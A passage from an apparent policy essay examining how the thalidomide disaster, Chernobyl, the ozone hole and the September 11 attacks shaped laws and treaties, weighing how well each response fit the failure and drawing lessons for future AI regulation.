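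Meanwhile Merrell had given over 1,200 doctors more than 2.5 million free thalidomide tablets, which they passed on to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The company called this a clinical trial, but Kelsey recalled that it had told many of the doctors the drug was about to go on sale and they need not bother much with records. The FDA believed that 30 or 40 doctors had the drug. It learned the real number in April 1962, five months after the German withdrawal. By then it had also discovered that Merrell had sent its first warning letter only to a limited group.

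Officials eventually found about 17 affected infants in the United States. Kelsey attributed ten of them to the trial supplies and at least seven to thalidomide their mothers had obtained overseas. She thought the count was incomplete because it left out miscarriages and stillbirths, and some doctors had kept poor records.

### How Kefauver's bill came back

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry over its prices. According to Hooper and Henderson's 2024 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he wanted to cut prices, shorten patents, curb the industry's marketing and make companies prove that their drugs worked. Few in Congress were interested.

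The disaster abroad was not enough to change that. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, recalled in Nieman Reports that the harm to thousands of children overseas had become widely known by April 1962. Yet a few weeks before mid-July, Kefauver's opponents met without his knowledge and gutted his bill.

One of Kefauver's aides then tipped off the *Post* about Kelsey. One reporter turned the story down, and an editor gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs. On July 15, Mintz reported how a stubborn official had prevented "what could have been an appalling American tragedy". Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed the 2.5 million tablets. Kelsey recalled that after five or six years of fighting over drug law, the opposition "suddenly melted away". Within weeks, according to Hooper and Henderson, President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling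 it too weak. Both chambers passed the amended bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October.

Congress was largely unmoved for the eight months between Lenz's warning and Mintz's article, then passed a law about three months after the article. Americans now had a heroine and a company to blame, and had learned that the drug had been in their own doctors' offices. The number of injured children abroad had not suddenly risen. Kefauver's office also helped to open the policy window that he is usually described as using.

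Congress removed most of the bill's measures on price competition, which had been its original purpose, so the version that passed was no longer the one he had wanted. When Kennedy signed it, Time (1962) reported that the bill had changed so many times that few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had enacted.

### Which parts fitted the failure

The main provisions of the 1962 law and the drug-trial rules that took effect in 1963 vary widely in how closely they match what happened with thalidomide in the United States.

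| What the law and rules required | What had happened with thalidomide | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | It worked well as a sedative but was unsafe in pregnancy | Poor |
| Companies must send the FDA safety data and a trial plan before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects at once | Merrell gave the drug to over 1,200 doctors, and the FDA knew of 30 or 40 | Close |
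| Patients must consent before taking an unapproved drug in a trial | Many patients did not know the drug was experimental | Close |
| The FDA gets wider powers to inspect and oversee manufacturing | Merrell's pills had no known manufacturing fault | Poor |
| The FDA gets more time before a drug wins approval by default | The 60-day limit could have let thalidomide through, but did not | Partial |

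The efficacy rule, which required makers to prove that a drug does what they claim, became the most important part of the law. Glauberman, in *The Real Thalidomide Baby* (1997), points out the irony that a failure of safety produced this rule, when the 1938 law already required proof of safety. Kefauver wanted the rule because a harmless but useless drug can still hurt patients who take it instead of one that works, but thalidomide had exposed a different danger.

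The rule fits slightly better than the table suggests. Kelsey's first objection was that Merrell's glowing claims weren't supported by proper trials. A company that must run careful trials to prove its drug works will also collect better evidence about side effects.

The new law probably could not have stopped thalidomide itself. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argued in 2007 that it would not have. The rodents that laboratories commonly used at the time would not have revealed the damage, and a trial of ordinary size might have included too few affected births to show a pattern. If they are right, Congress fixed the careless distribution of experimental drugs but did much less about the larger risk that the standard tests could miss a drug that deforms a fetus.

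Even the rules that fit the problem well took time to work. Kelsey took charge of the new branch that reviewed trials, which had about a dozen doctors and received some two or three hundred applications at the start. Soon companies distributed another experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, just as widely, and the FDA again found out afterwards which doctors had it. A reorganisation in the mid-1960s left nobody responsible for catching doctors who ran poor or fraudulent trials. In 1967 the agency set up a separate unit for that, with four people including a secretary. The response lag for this part of the reform was therefore at least four years, even though the regulator already existed and Congress had voted unanimously.

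### The dispute over what the law cost

According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-ingredient drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade, a drop of about two-thirds. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, so in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. Hooper and Henderson report that actual approvals were 61 per cent below his estimate.

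If both figures describe the same drugs, 15.7 is the remaining 39 per cent of the projection, so the projection was about 40 drugs a year. The law would then have reduced the number of new drugs by about 25 a year, which matches the figure Glauberman takes from Peltzman's testimony to Congress.

Peltzman concluded that the law had not mainly removed bad drugs. If the 25 drugs lost each year had been useless, losing them would not have mattered. He wrote that the law's effect was as if "an arbitrary marketing quota" had applied to new drugs after 1962.

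Hooper and Henderson go further and call the law a second thalidomide disaster, worse than the first. They argue that for six decades patients have died for lack of medicines that companies never developed. They cite an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that new drugs account for three-quarters of the recent gain in life expectancy. They also cite the rise in the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing one drug to market, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. They would keep a safety check but drop the efficacy rule, which they blame for most of the delay and expense.

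Their case is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size. They give no estimate of deaths, and they accept that nobody knows how many drugs are missing. Most of the rise in costs came decades after 1962, so the law alone cannot explain it. Thalidomide also frightened companies, doctors and patients as well as Congress, so some of the fall in new drugs may be due to the disaster rather than the law. This weakens Peltzman's projection, as it would any similar study.

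Defenders of the law reply that the old total included many drugs that did not work. The 1962 amendments also applied to medicines that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the agency spent years reviewing them and took many off the market because it found no good evidence that they worked. Counting those drugs as equal to penicillin overstates what patients lost.

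Hooper and Henderson answer that doctors and patients can find out whether a drug works by trying it. But many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who sees a few dozen patients cannot easily tell a useful pill from a useless one. Doctors also cannot simply rely on what drug companies tell them. According to another Cato Institute article, manufacturers made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where markets were freer, than in the United States.

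In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces the FDA's power over the drug industry to its reputation. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the book magisterial and highlights its evidence that officials used their opportunities to expand the agency's influence. An agency that seeks influence can still provide something valuable if doctors trust its approval enough to prescribe a drug they have never used, and counting new drugs does not measure that trust.

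The balance between lives saved and lives lost remains uncertain, but Congress was slow to look for the losses. Glauberman quotes a former head of the FDA as saying that Congress had held hundreds of hearings on drugs the agency should not have approved and hardly any on drugs it had failed to approve. Newspapers could show children injured by thalidomide but not the patients who died because a drug was never developed. The main corrections came decades later, when Congress offered incentives for rare-disease drugs in 1983 and the FDA began creating faster routes for urgent medicines in 1987, starting with AIDS treatments.

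### What a ready-made bill brings with it

Both laws passed much sooner because a bill was already in Congress. The 1938 act became law about eight months after the first reports of deaths from the elixir, and the 1962 amendments about three months after Mintz's article. Drafting either law from scratch and negotiating it with so many interests would have taken longer.

A bill written before a disaster reflects what its sponsor was worried about at the time. Kefauver was worried that the drug industry charged too much for drugs of doubtful value, so the law that followed thalidomide required proof that drugs work. If Hooper and Henderson are right, most of the law's costs come from that requirement. A rule that fits the disaster poorly can miss its target and also impose costs that may last sixty years.

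Some of the provisions that best fitted the problems they addressed were added late, by people who had looked at what went wrong. Examples are the new-drug clause of 1938 and the consent rule of 1962, which Senator Jacob Javits added at the last minute. Kelsey linked the consent rule to the FDA's visits to more than a thousand doctors, during which the agency learned how many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug. This supports the suggestion in *Policy Shock* that governments should have permanent investigators ready before a crisis.

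Of the older provisions, the one on efficacy passed and those on drug prices did not, although neither subject had anything to do with thalidomide. Mintz attributes this to the industry finding price competition far more repugnant than tests of safety and efficacy. The companies avoided the provisions they most opposed even when public anger was at its height.

People who draft AI laws before a disaster can expect the same advantage in speed and the same difficulty with fit, because their proposals will address the failures they foresee now. If the disaster is of another kind, the outcome will depend on whether investigators can establish the cause while legislators are still willing to change the text, a period that lasted about three months in 1962.

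## Chernobyl, the ozone hole and agreements between states

Congress could tighten American drug law on its own, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a disaster has to prompt many governments to act at once, including some that profit from the dangerous activity. Two shocks of the 1980s seem to have done this. States adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. They agreed on a treaty to cut the production of ozone-destroying chemicals a little over two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica. The ozone treaty did far more than the nuclear conventions to remove the danger it addressed, though it took much longer to agree.

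### From the explosion to a Swedish alarm

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986, during a safety test. A reactor needs electricity for its pumps and instruments even after it shuts down, and the operators wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could supply enough until the diesel generators started. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, they kept the test going by withdrawing most of the control rods, which restrain the chain reaction, and switching off important safety systems. When the power began to surge, they dropped the rods back in, which probably made the surge worse because of a flaw in the rods' design. The fuel ruptured, a steam explosion lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne cover, and the graphite in the core caught fire.

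The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors. On the morning of April 28, workers leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off the radiation monitors at the gate. They had just crossed open ground, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The plant's managers found nothing wrong in their reactors but evacuated all nonessential staff.

Sweden also had a network of sensitive air samplers, designed to check whether other countries were obeying bans on nuclear weapons tests. The defence institute that ran the network heard about Forsmark at 12:15 p.m. and then analysed its latest sample from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m., three hours after the first report, the institute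 had a list of five possible Soviet sites that included Chernobyl. Moscow announced the accident that evening, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Tracing the accident to a Soviet reactor therefore took hours and did not depend on Soviet honesty, but finding out why the reactor had exploded took years. The first international review, in August and September 1986, put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the same group of experts revised its report and gave much more weight to the design of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl. Soviet authorities had known about some of its defects. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had exposed weaknesses, and engineers had discovered the flaw in the control rods at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983.

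Diplomats could agree on a duty to warn other countries before the second answer came, because they needed to know only that a reactor had contaminated much of Europe and that the Soviet government had kept quiet.

### Two conventions in five months

The Soviet Union was already a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On May 21, less than four weeks after the explosion, the agency's Board of Governors ordered work on two treaties. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met from July 21 to August 15 and agreed on both texts by consensus. The General Conference adopted them on September 26. Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, calls this a speed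 record for agreements between governments.

The experts had earlier agreements and guidelines to work from. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) traces the idea back to an agreement on emergency help that the Nordic countries signed in 1963, and to model agreements that the agency sent to its members in 1967. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) anticipated the treaties more directly, and the Board told the experts to take both into account. As with the American drug laws, much of the thinking was older than the disaster, but governments had treated it as advice until Chernobyl persuaded them to make it an obligation.

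The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that without the IAEA the same treaties would probably have taken years. Western governments might have distrusted a conference that Moscow called, and Moscow might have stayed away from one that they called. The newsletter's comparisons are weaker than this argument. One is the United Nations treaty on the law of the sea, which took nine years to negotiate but divided up rights to the oceans, whereas the nuclear treaties required very little of states.

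The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident at a reactor or other nuclear facility it is responsible for may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The government must then share what it knows about the accident's time, place and assumed cause, the material released and the weather that will carry it. Reporting other accidents, such as those involving nuclear weapons, is optional. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to notify. Unresolved disputes go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

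Under the second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state can ask others for help, and each decides whether it can give any. Brazil made the first request in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine.

The notification treaty directly addresses one of the failures at Chernobyl. It would have obliged the Soviet Union to alert Sweden, which instead found out through a gate monitor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties. But neither treaty sets rules for designing or running a reactor. At the same session, the General Conference declared that nuclear energy would continue to be important and that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

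Governments had reasons to stop there. In the IAEA record of the session, one delegate says the future of the nuclear industry was at stake, along with some developing countries' hopes of cheap electricity. A duty to report accidents might reassure the public without closing any plants, and it placed almost no burden on a government that did not expect an accident.

### Who made the reactors safer

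The improvements to reactors themselves came mostly by other routes. One began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was much less harmful than Chernobyl. A commission appointed by President Carter prompted the American regulator to change operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979 the country's nuclear companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shows members how they compare with one another. The companies had good reason to police one another, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against them all.

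Fischer writes that the Soviet nuclear industry seemed to learn almost nothing from Three Mile Island. He suggests that in a closed, centrally run economy, foreign experience could change practice only if the people giving the orders understood it and acted on it. After Chernobyl, plant operators from both sides of the Cold War formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989, three years after the accident. They copied the system of inspections by fellow operators used by INPO, which Americans had created after the nearly harmless accident at Three Mile Island.

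The IAEA had offered a similar service since 1983, sending teams of experts to examine how plants were run. Requests for these teams rose from six in 1986 to eleven in 1989, and by the end of 1995 all but three of the agency's members with working power reactors had received one. The teams come only by invitation, and their advice is not binding. If they find a glaring danger, the agency writes to the government and urges it to act.

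Engineers meanwhile changed the control rods and fuel in the RBMK reactors that were still running, and made emergency shutdown faster. Ten years after the accident, an international conference in Vienna concluded that a repeat of the same sequence "seems no longer practically possible". These changes closely matched what had gone wrong, and no treaty required them. Other defects remained, mainly because the countries concerned were short of money, and progress varied widely between plants. Sweden paid for some of the work at Ignalina, across the Baltic. Lithuania closed that plant in 2009 because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership. The Union had leverage that the IAEA lacked, because it could withhold something Lithuania wanted.

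States adopted a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994. It came into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Its members must separate the nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. They must also review the safety of old plants and improve or close those that fall short, though they may consider their energy needs when deciding how soon. The convention contains general principles instead of detailed technical standards. Every three years, governments report on themselves and question one another about the reports. Under the convention, nobody can fine a government that gives poor answers or shut one of its reactors.

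### Fukushima and the missing treaty

Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011. The water disabled most of the backup generators, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention required regulation to be separate from promotion. Years of reports and questions from other governments had not changed this arrangement.

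Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two accidents rated at the highest level of the international scale for nuclear events. Yet Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan at the IAEA, as The Option Space points out, partly because the treaties on notification and assistance already existed. Much of the radioactive material also blew over the Pacific, so other countries suffered far less than Sweden or Austria had in 1986.

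The Fukushima accident changed nuclear regulation in Japan much more than it changed international law. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012 and kept most of its reactors shut for years while operators tried to meet stricter rules. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that new plants would have to prevent long-term contamination outside the site and old plants would have to move towards the same standard. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration that repeated much of the proposal.

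### The cost of turning away from nuclear power

Chernobyl also turned many people against nuclear power altogether. In Finland, favourable opinions of it fell from 35 to 22 per cent. In Italy, a 1987 referendum led to the closure of the country's existing plants and a ban on new ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). None of those plants used Chernobyl's reactor design, the RBMK. Italy went on to import electricity from France, where the accident had hardly affected the nuclear programme.

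Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in a preliminary draft of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate how many fewer reactors the world has because of the retreat after Chernobyl. They compare the yearly change in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. In their simplest comparison, the average country gained 0.301 fewer reactors a year after 1986 than before. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to a shortfall of about 389 reactors.

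They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the air over the nearest city cleared after a nuclear plant opened. From the resulting gain in life expectancy, they estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying the two figures gives a worldwide loss of some 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the total literally. They also could not quantify the main benefit of fewer reactors, a lower chance of a meltdown.

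The first figure is doubtful because the comparison attributes to Chernobyl the effects of everything else that changed after 1986. Fischer dates the sharp fall in Western demand for new plants to the early 1980s. Reactors take many years to build, so most of those that opened or failed to open in the late 1980s depended on decisions from the decade before. American companies had already cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, which weakens the claim in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist's commentary on the paper, that it shows Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The number of working reactors kept rising until after Chernobyl because companies were still finishing ones they had ordered long before. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a related working paper, finds that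 the accident lengthened construction delays in democracies. Those delays could have kept some half-built reactors from opening, but they do not explain the sharp fall in orders years earlier.

The multiplication probably exaggerates the loss. It applies the health benefit estimated for a whole plant to each of the 389 missing reactors, and many plants have two or more reactors.

A rough check suggests that the exaggeration is large. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year. If the number was as high as 10,000 and each person lost ten years of life, the loss over 38 years would be 3.8 million years of life. Makarin and colleagues assume 173 missing American plants, which would raise the total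 to about 6.3 million. Their figure for the United States is more than twenty times that. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s and 1990s than in 2005, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An estimate presented at the 1996 conference in Vienna was that Chernobyl would eventually cause about 6,600 cancer deaths among the 7.1 million people living in contaminated areas. If each person who died lost twenty years of life, the total would be 132,000 years. Even one per cent of the worldwide estimate for air pollution is about 3 million years. This comparison leaves out the hardship of more than 300,000 people who had to move, and any accidents that a larger nuclear industry would have had. Still, it is quite possible that more people died because countries responded to Chernobyl by burning coal instead of building reactors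 than died from the accident itself.

Germany's response to Fukushima allows a firmer estimate, because Germany closed reactors that were already working. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap. According to Makarin and colleagues' summary of the study, the closures cost society three to eight billion euros a year. Most of that comes from the value the study places on lives shortened by air pollution, so a lower value would reduce the total. Fukushima was only one cause of the closures. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the life of its reactors only months before the accident, so some of them would have closed before long anyway.

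Some groups had a financial interest in the public's fear. British mining unions sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the sponsored members made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than their colleagues, when the average for all members was 0.02. They did not speak more about hospitals, health or clean water, which suggests that they were not simply more worried about safety. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress after the accident but not before it. This is consistent with the companies buying influence but does not prove it. Policy entrepreneurs can use a shock for their own purposes, and those with a proposal ready may be the technology's commercial rivals.

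The retreat was also poorly matched to what went wrong at Chernobyl. When democracies stopped building reactors, they kept the old ones running longer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that this raised the average age of reactors in democracies by nearly four years relative to reactors elsewhere. They also estimate that older reactors have more accidents, so people who feared nuclear power ended up with fewer but riskier reactors.

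### The theory, the treaties and the hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they reach the ozone layer intact. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

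Nobody had yet measured such a loss of ozone. People often misremember the order in which the evidence and the agreements arrived, placing the hole first.

| Date | What happened | What scientists knew about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | A plausible theory, with no measured loss |
| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention | Models predict a small, gradual loss |
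| May 1985 | British scientists report the hole over Antarctica | A very large loss, with no agreed explanation |
| September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol | Chlorine suspected, but winds and the solar cycle not yet ruled out |
| March 1988 | An international panel reviews the evidence | Chlorine from industrial chemicals is the main cause |

The Option Space says that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years after 1974. That is too sweeping, since the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on the theory alone, and a few other countries did the same. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and the scientific case seemed to be getting weaker. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued use would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and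 4 per cent.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had, while the European Community wanted only a cap on the capacity to produce CFCs, which it already had. They settled for a promise to share research and a resolution to negotiate controls, if possible by 1987.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. No model had predicted anything like it. The three scientists suspected CFCs, but others thought unusual winds or changes in the sun might be responsible.

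### Whether the hole moved the negotiators

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole had little influence on the Montreal Protocol. Delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. Benedick credited governments with acting on a theory about future harm before they had proof of any.

Karen Litfin, a political scientist, disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that delegates still knew about the hole even if they left it off the agenda. It had discredited the models that predicted slow, small ozone losses, and it made precaution sound reasonable to people who would earlier have asked for more evidence. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is closer to Benedick. He gives more of the credit to American officials and the large international scientific assessment they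 used, which concluded that growing use of CFCs would cause serious ozone losses whatever was happening over Antarctica.

The timetable supports Benedick, because governments had agreed to negotiate before the public heard of the hole. American officials also faced a 1984 lawsuit by environmental campaigners to force them to regulate CFCs at home, and they preferred a treaty that would also bind foreign companies. The change in the American position is better evidence for Litfin. In early 1985 the United States was asking for a ban on spray cans, and by the end of 1986 it wanted to phase out almost all CFCs. But the new scientific assessment and news of the hole both came between those dates, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to the change.

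The hole's effect on policy is much easier to see after the agreement. In August and September 1987, aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile. As they entered, their instruments recorded a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, and a fall in ozone. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing in Montreal. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that industrial chemicals were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone was also declining over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. After that, pressure for a complete ban grew quickly.

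### Substitutes and DuPont

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The Option Space says that DuPont had developed profitable alternatives by the time of the negotiations, and that this turned the company from a powerful opponent into a supporter. If that were right, governments would have been lucky that the alternatives already existed.

In 1986 DuPont knew which chemicals were promising substitutes for CFCs, but it did not yet have factories to make them or complete tests of their safety. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked too expensive to sell. In 1986 it said it could have some on the market in about five years if governments gave customers a reason to pay for them. That September it came out in favor of international limits on the growth of CFCs.

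DuPont also did not support a ban. On March 4, 1988, its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later the scientific panel reported, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was better placed than most rivals to sell substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol helped create the substitutes that later made stricter rules possible. A company would not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a more expensive refrigerant while its competitors could keep selling the cheap one. Once governments had committed to cuts, the investment looked sensible.

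### Why the first cuts were too small

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1999. Developing countries had ten more years. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between the American proposal to end nearly all use and the European preference for little more than a freeze.

Halving CFC releases would not have stopped the chemicals from building up, because they last so long in the air. Suppose the atmosphere holds 400 units of a CFC and 1 per cent of it, or 4 units, breaks down each year. If people release 20 units a year, the total grows by 16 in the first year. If they release 10, it still grows by 6, and it keeps rising towards 1,000, the level at which 10 units would break down each year. To hold the total at 400, people would have to cut releases from 20 units to 4, or by 80 per cent. These round numbers are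 close to the real ones for CFC-12, a common refrigerant at the time. Even holding the total steady would not have closed the ozone hole, which had opened when there was less chlorine in the air.

The negotiators had made this easy to correct. Governments had to review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority that accounted for enough of the world's CFC use could tighten the cuts for everyone without sending a new treaty to each parliament. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. In London in 1990, the members agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. Every state has since joined, and The Option Space puts the fall in ozone-destroying substances at 98 per cent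 since 1990. Scientists expect the hole to close in the 2060s.

The fit was therefore poor in 1987 and very good by 1992, about seven years after the discovery of the hole and eighteen after the hypothesis. The atmosphere will need several more decades to recover. The delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly enough for governments to set a weak limit first and correct it later.

### Visible victims and binding limits

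The ozone treaty forced companies to stop making a profitable product, and the agreements that followed Chernobyl did not. Yet Chernobyl had most of what people expect of a shock that leads to a treaty. It killed firefighters and plant workers within weeks, contaminated other countries' milk and meat, and had an obvious source. An international agency was also ready to draft the agreement. The ozone hole lay over a continent where almost nobody lives, and nobody could name a person it had killed. Estimates of its death toll were projections, such as an American government estimate of more than three million extra skin cancer deaths among people alive then or born by 2075.

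The difference has a lot to do with what each treaty required states to give up. Strict rules on reactor design would have closed plants that supplied a large part of some countries' electricity, and few governments wanted foreigners to decide which ones. A small number of companies made CFCs, which were a minor business for most of them, and their customers could switch to something else. A country could also do little to protect the ozone layer above it while others kept releasing CFCs, so even governments that had already acted needed an agreement with the rest.

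If states responded to an AI disaster as they did to Chernobyl, their first treaty would probably require them to warn one another about dangerous incidents. The Option Space notes that AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to draft one quickly, and that investigators may find it harder to trace an AI failure than radioactive fallout. Such a treaty would be useful, but limits on how companies build frontier models would be more like rules on reactor design. States took eight years to negotiate those, and agreed only on general principles that nobody can enforce. The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent for binding limits, but DuPont could replace CFCs with another refrigerant, whereas a company that had to stop building more capable models might have nothing comparable to sell instead.

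## What the September 11 attacks changed and what they could not

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The United States could respond without waiting for other countries to agree, and Congress had about as much political will as a legislature ever gets. It passed two major laws in under ten weeks. Some parts of those laws were excellent value, while others achieved very little for their cost. Congress passed no law regulating the companies involved in encryption and online privacy, which Americans had been arguing about for years.

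### Two laws in ten weeks

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. It let intelligence investigators use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. It also gave them wider access to business records, made it easier for police and intelligence agencies to share information, and added terrorism and computer crimes to the offences that can justify a wiretap.

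Many of these ideas predated the attacks. *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a government defence of the law, notes that police could already use roving wiretaps against drug dealers and other ordinary criminals. Senator Joe Biden told the Senate, "What's good for the mob should be good for terrorists." In 1995, Senator Joseph Lieberman had tried and failed to widen wiretap powers in terrorism cases. People also proposed measures that had little to do with the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) lists measures against illegal internet gambling among those that Congress considered but left out.

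The attacks reversed the debate on surveillance. Peter Swire, formerly President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, recalls in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* that in the autumn of 2000 the administration backed a bill to make it harder for police to read people's email, and leading Republicans complained that it did not protect privacy enough. A year later Congress made such surveillance easier.

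Congress also legislated before anyone had properly investigated what went wrong. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. It found that the CIA had known about two of the future hijackers since early 2000 but did not ask to have them put on a watchlist until August 2001. The provisions on sharing information suited this failure well, but the case for collecting much more information was weaker because the agencies had not used what they already had.

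Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gave the new agency a year to replace private checkpoint staff with federal employees, and required machines to check all hold luggage for explosives by the end of 2002. It also called for stronger cockpit doors and many more air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996 to certify the companies that ran checkpoints, but five years later the agency had still not finished the rule for doing so.

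Better screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, who carried small knives at a time when the rules allowed blades under four inches. Stronger cockpit doors addressed the method of attack much more directly, because the plot depended on reaching the controls. Airlines had until April 2003, about 19 months after the attacks, to install doors that met the new standard. That was fast compared with the decade it took for a reactor safety treaty to come into force after Chernobyl.

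### What the doors and the marshals bought

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, asked in 2008 whether hardened cockpit doors and air marshals were worth the money. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes their estimates of what each measure cost and how much it reduced the risk. Infowarrior's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security*, which reproduces their paper's abstract, gives the resulting cost per life saved.

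The cost per life saved is a measure's yearly cost divided by the number of lives it saves in a year. The figures imply that about 300 lives a year were at risk, the equivalent of one attack on the scale of September 11 every ten years. Marshals reduced that risk by 1.67 per cent, or five deaths a year, at a cost of $900 million a year.

| | Reinforced cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
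| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year, out of 300 at risk | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

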